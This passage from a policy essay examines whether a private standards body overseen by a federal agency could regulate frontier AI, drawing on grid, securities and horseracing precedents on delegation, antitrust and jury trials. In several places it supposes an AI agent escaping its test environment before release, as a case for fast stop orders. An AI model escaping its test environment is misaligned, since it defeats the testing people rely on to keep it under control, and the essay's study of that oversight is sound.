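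Public members could also widen the agenda. Gondwe objects that Google's plan reserves its new regulator for dramatic dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leaves more familiar harms mostly to existing law. His example is a local newsroom that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarize its reporting, although no chatbot has clearly copied an article. A safety regulator is poorly suited to fix that problem, and adding it to the agenda could distract the staff from catastrophic risks. But he is right that if developers decide which harms count, a strict rule can still miss what worries the public.

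### A supervisor that can rewrite the rules

FERC depends on the industry's votes because it cannot rewrite the rules itself. Critics in NERC's early years described FERC as "powerless to make things happen, yet still liable for failure". In 2010 the average standard took 21.7 months to get through NERC's process, and a backlog of standards that FERC wanted revised was building up.

In 1934, Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The exchanges did not regulate themselves well enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change their rules and write its own.

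Cato accepts that some of this change was justified but argues that each additional approval or appeal makes the private body slower and more like a government agency, until it loses the speed it was created for. Macey and colleagues see more government control as the solution. Under their boldest proposal, FERC would write the grid standards itself and NERC would only advise.

Cato would divide the work among several specialized private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum that all of them had to meet. The private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, but they could not punish a developer or stop a model without a federal agency.

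Separating technical work from punishment is sensible, and it resembles how fines are handled on the grid. Dividing the work by subject is harder to defend. An agent that escapes from a test does not clearly belong to a cybersecurity regulator or a health department, and several bodies would compete for the few people able to test it. Cato itself warns that developers might look for the most lenient body. Research that Macey and colleagues cite also suggests that governments find self-regulation harder to supervise when they divide the job among many regulators.

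### Would smaller developers be shut out?

Rules can also be too strict for companies trying to compete with the incumbents. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that on September 15, 2026, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when AI companies ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks such companies want barriers that will "insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, which had just asked for an exemption.

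Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. He wrote that if AI is as important as its developers claim, its rules cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Compliance costs could weigh more heavily on small companies. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 percent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Most of the proposals exempt small developers at first, through a threshold of computing power or revenue. If the threshold were based only on computing power, a small company that built a frontier model would lose the exemption just as it began to compete with the leaders.

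Open-model developers face a different problem because they publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it. A company that runs its models on its own servers can follow a rule requiring it to monitor every user or be able to withdraw a model after release, but a developer that publishes its weights can't. Five developers of closed models could adopt such a rule out of sincere concern for safety and still eliminate a group of competitors. Macey and colleagues make a similar complaint about NERC's treatment of newer kinds of power plant.

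Exempting open models would leave a serious gap, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. A fairer rule would set the same limit on dangerous capabilities for every developer and require tests before release, when open-model developers can still comply. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board of his proposed body, which would help them object to rules that only closed models can meet.

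Ferguson said in August that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. If he is right, more companies will reach the frontier. That would help competition, but it would also make the industry larger and more varied, and so less able to police itself, as happened on the grid when independent generators arrived.

### Safety agreements and antitrust law

In his September 12 call for slower development, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

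Current and former antitrust officials mostly think joint safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to hold the company's talks with Anthropic and Google.

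In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical details of cyber threats, as long as they did not share competitive information such as prices or business plans. By that precedent, two developers could probably tell each other how an agent had escaped from a test.

But the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on a pace of development or on release dates. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a plan to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing laws on joint research protect it only in part. The Justice Department can say in advance whether it intends to object to a specific plan, but private parties could still sue. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinated delays needed special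 protection.

A delay ordered by a government supervisor would be easier to defend than one the companies arranged among themselves. But supervision can also protect a cartel. The New York Stock Exchange fixed its members' minimum commissions for most of its history, including four decades under the SEC. The SEC ended the practice in May 1975, and the Supreme Court ruled the following month that antitrust law had not applied to it because the SEC had the power to supervise the rates. To guard against this on the grid, Section 215 forbids FERC to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. An AI law could include the same clause and require the supervisor to explain publicly why a delay was necessary for safety and when it would end.

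## Can Congress lawfully delegate this power to a private body?

The Constitution also requires a supervisor that can overrule the industry body. It gives lawmaking power to Congress and executive power to the President, and under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not hand either to a private organization that no agency controls. An AI body with powers like NERC's would probably satisfy this doctrine, but one that could stop a model's release on its own authority might not.

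### From coal mines to telephone service

In the 1930s Congress let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with their workers and then bound smaller mines to the same terms. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) recounts. The Court objected that the producers were private parties whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

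Congress then amended the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this version because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

The Court applied the same test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private nonprofit estimates the costs of a fund that subsidizes telecom service, and the FCC uses the estimates to decide how much carriers must pay. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court answered that the estimates could not take effect without the agency's approval, and that this was enough "regardless of how freely given" the approval was. This reasoning would help an AI body survive a similar challenge, since a supervising agency with few engineers will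 often approve what the experts send it. But the nonprofit in that case made no policy and the FCC appointed its board, whereas an AI body that decided how much danger a model may pose would be making policy.

### The horseracing cases

The closest recent test involves the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that writes and enforces rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC oversight. Congress modelled it on FINRA but at first left out the supervising agency's power to change rules. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the Authority's judgment.

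The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found this unconstitutional in November 2022. Congress soon gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, agree that the change fixed the rulemaking problem.

They disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue for injunctions without asking the FTC. The FTC can reverse a fine later, but the fine takes effect immediately unless the FTC or an administrative judge suspends it. The Fifth Circuit declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). It compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the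 tickets afterward. The enthusiasts would clearly be enforcing the law. The court also noted that an owner who settles may never get a review.

The Sixth Circuit had upheld the law for a second time in December 2025, Courthouse News Service reported. It reasoned that the FTC could adopt a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before pursuing a case. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot rewrite a division of labour that Congress put in the statute. Parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court to decide, and the federal government wants it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The petitions were still pending on September 8, 2026.

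An AI statute could avoid this dispute by stating the permission requirement explicitly. Relying on the Sixth Circuit's more generous view would be risky, because a developer based in Texas could probably bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit.

FINRA has had a similar problem, even though the SEC can change its rules, enforce them directly and remove its directors for cause. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through an expedited procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it and could have put the firm out of business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably win its nondelegation claim on this point, and it barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the disciplinary case continue. The ruling was preliminary,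 but it suggests that even a closely supervised body needs approval before it imposes a sanction that a later reversal could not undo.

### How NERC compares

| | Agency's power over rules | When a sanction takes effect | Can the agency enforce the rules itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horseracing Authority, original law | FTC checks consistency with the statute | At once, unless suspended | No |
| Horseracing Authority, amended law | FTC can change any rule | At once, unless suspended | No, on the Fifth Circuit's reading |
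| FINRA | SEC can change any rule | At once for the expulsion FINRA sought in *Alpine* | Yes |
| NERC | FERC approves or remands | At least 31 days after NERC files it with FERC | Yes |

NERC's enforcement power is easier to defend than the horseracing Authority's. FERC has a month to stop a penalty before it takes effect, and it can bring a case without NERC. Section 215 also does not let NERC sue for injunctions. A challenger could still object that NERC and its regional entities choose whom to investigate without asking FERC, since that kind of discretion was part of what troubled the Fifth Circuit in the horseracing case.

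NERC's legal position is weaker because FERC cannot rewrite its standards. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated that a supervisor must be able to edit a private body's rules. If the power to reject a rule is enough, NERC meets the requirement. *Consumers' Research* supports that reading, though the Court also mentioned that the FCC could revise the nonprofit's figures. FERC's power to reject rules is broader than the FTC's was under the original horseracing law, because FERC can reject a standard it considers contrary to the public interest.

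A challenger's best case would involve a standard that FERC had approved and later regretted. Section 215 does not expressly let FERC amend or cancel such a standard, so companies must obey it until FERC approves a replacement proposed by NERC. A court would probably uphold the arrangement because FERC approved the original standard, but an AI statute could easily remove the doubt.

### Stopping a release at once

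Suppose an AI standards body discovers that a model due for release the next morning can escape from its test environment. If the body's order binds the developer immediately and the agency can review it only afterward, the order has the same defect as the expulsion in *Alpine*. The developer could lose customers to a rival before any government official had looked at the evidence.

NERC's procedure would cure the legal defect, but it would be too slow to stop a model's release. Section 215 lets NERC's sanctions include limits on a company's "activities, functions, or operations", which is the closest thing in the grid law to a stop order. Like NERC's other sanctions, though, such a limit has to wait 31 days to take effect, and the developer could release the model in that time.

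Under a better arrangement, the private body would recommend a stop and an agency official would sign the order. The official could act within hours, since *Consumers' Research* does not require a long review. The developer could have a hearing a few days later. The agency would need a qualified person on call every night, and if that person refused to sign, the private body could not stop the release.

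Congress could also forbid the release of any covered model until the agency cleared it. The private body would run the tests, and a developer whose model failed could still ask the agency for clearance. The developer needs this right because otherwise the body could block a model by withholding a pass. The compulsory tests that Hassabis proposes could take this form.

A stop order also raises the *Carter Coal* objection if a developer's rivals help decide whether to issue it. The horseracing Authority survived a similar challenge because its statute excludes people with financial interests in the horses from its board. The challengers had offered biographies of committee members but no proof of an actual conflict. An AI law could let developers' engineers help design the tests but keep them out of any decision about a competitor's model.

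### A body created by executive order

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot by itself require private companies to join a standards body or pay its fines. The President needs authority from the Constitution or Congress, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. An order could therefore give a new body binding powers only if an existing statute allowed it.

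The voluntary body Thomas proposes under the Defense Production Act would be a more modest start. It would draft testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy models only from developers that followed the guidelines.

This version would raise fewer nondelegation problems because the body would have little government power to misuse. But a developer that sold nothing to the government could ignore the guidelines, and a later president could drop the purchasing condition. If government contracts became too valuable for any developer to give up, a court might look more closely at who was actually making the rules. CAISI's approval would then matter legally as well as technically.

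### Jury trials before fines

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its in-house judges, because the defendant has a right to a jury. The Court limited that ruling on June 4, 2026, when it upheld the FCC's procedure for fining carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

The FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Both carriers paid, then appealed because they had not had a jury trial, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. The carriers did not have to pay right away, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). If a carrier refuses to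 pay, the government must sue to collect, and a jury can consider the facts afresh. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) notes that the Court relied partly on this right, which is explicit in the statute.

Section 215 does not provide for a jury trial. A penalty can take effect while FERC is still reviewing it, and FERC's hearing may consist only of NERC's record and the company's arguments. NERC could argue that a penalty for failing to trim trees near a power line has little in common with a fraud case. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed workplace-safety fines without a jury because Congress had created duties that did not exist at common law, and *Jarkesy* narrowed that decision without overruling it.

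The same distinction would apply under an AI law. A fine for skipping a required test enforces a new duty, while a fine for lying to customers about a model's safety looks much more like fraud. If the statute gave developers the same right to a jury that carriers have, there would be no need to decide which kind of fine was at issue. It would also delay payment, since a company that refused to pay could keep its money until the government won in court.

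Litigants are already combining this claim with a nondelegation claim. In October 2026, a Florida horse trainer asked a federal court to cancel doping sanctions on both grounds (Minsky 2026, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*).

### Who controls the supervisor

For most of the past century, Congress could protect the heads of agencies such as the FTC from being fired over a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court ended this protection for FTC commissioners on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 6–3 decision that overruled a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says the ruling lets the President remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. The Court preserved the Federal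 Reserve's independence in a separate ruling the same day.

FERC's commissioners have similar statutory protection from dismissal, but it probably no longer holds. A president who disliked a grid standard could threaten to dismiss the commissioners who favoured it. The pressure could be stronger for AI, because a president may want a particular model released quickly or a particular company punished.

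Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from the private body's board, whose members the President could not remove. He is partly right, because a board with that protection can publish its findings and refuse to propose a bad rule. But the nondelegation doctrine requires the agency to make the final decision, and the President controls the agency. The board's independence therefore matters less as Congress gives the agency more power to edit the board's rules.

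Congress cannot avoid this problem by appointing the board itself and calling the body private. Courts ask whether the government created the organization by law, for public purposes, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Amtrak, the passenger railroad, met this test and counts as part of the government. The horseracing Authority did not, because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware before the law passed and the government has no role in choosing its board. An AI body with a government-appointed majority on its board would risk becoming a public agency. The Constitution would then require the President, a court or a department head to appoint its officers, and the President might also be able to remove them.

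### Free-speech objections

Courts have ruled on related speech claims but have not settled how the First Amendment applies to limits on releasing a model. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, though the government may still regulate what the code does. Model weights are a harder case because, unlike source code, they are billions of numbers from which a reader can learn very little.

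A rule requiring tests of whether a model can break into a computer network would be easier to defend against a free speech claim than one that judged the political content of its answers. Reporting duties can also raise speech claims. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish factual test results is less vulnerable because it does not make a company take a position on a political issue.

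### What the statute should say

A cautious drafter would go further than Section 215 in several places:

- The agency approves every rule before it takes effect and can amend or cancel one itself, after public comment and with written reasons that a court can review.
- The body needs the agency's permission to issue a subpoena, start a penalty case or sue, and only an agency official can sign an emergency stop order.
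- The agency can enforce the rules directly and can replace the body if it fails.
- Nobody with a financial interest in a developer or its rivals decides a case about that developer.
- The government does not appoint most of the board.
- A developer can refuse to pay a fine until the government has proved its case to a jury.

Under these terms, a private body would lose some of the speed that makes it attractive, mostly in enforcement. Its engineers could still design tests and examine models without waiting for permission, as long as developers had to cooperate under rules the agency had approved. The statute should also transfer the body's enforcement powers to the agency automatically if judges strike them down, as the Fifth Circuit did in horseracing. The safety rules would then still bind developers while Congress worked on a replacement.
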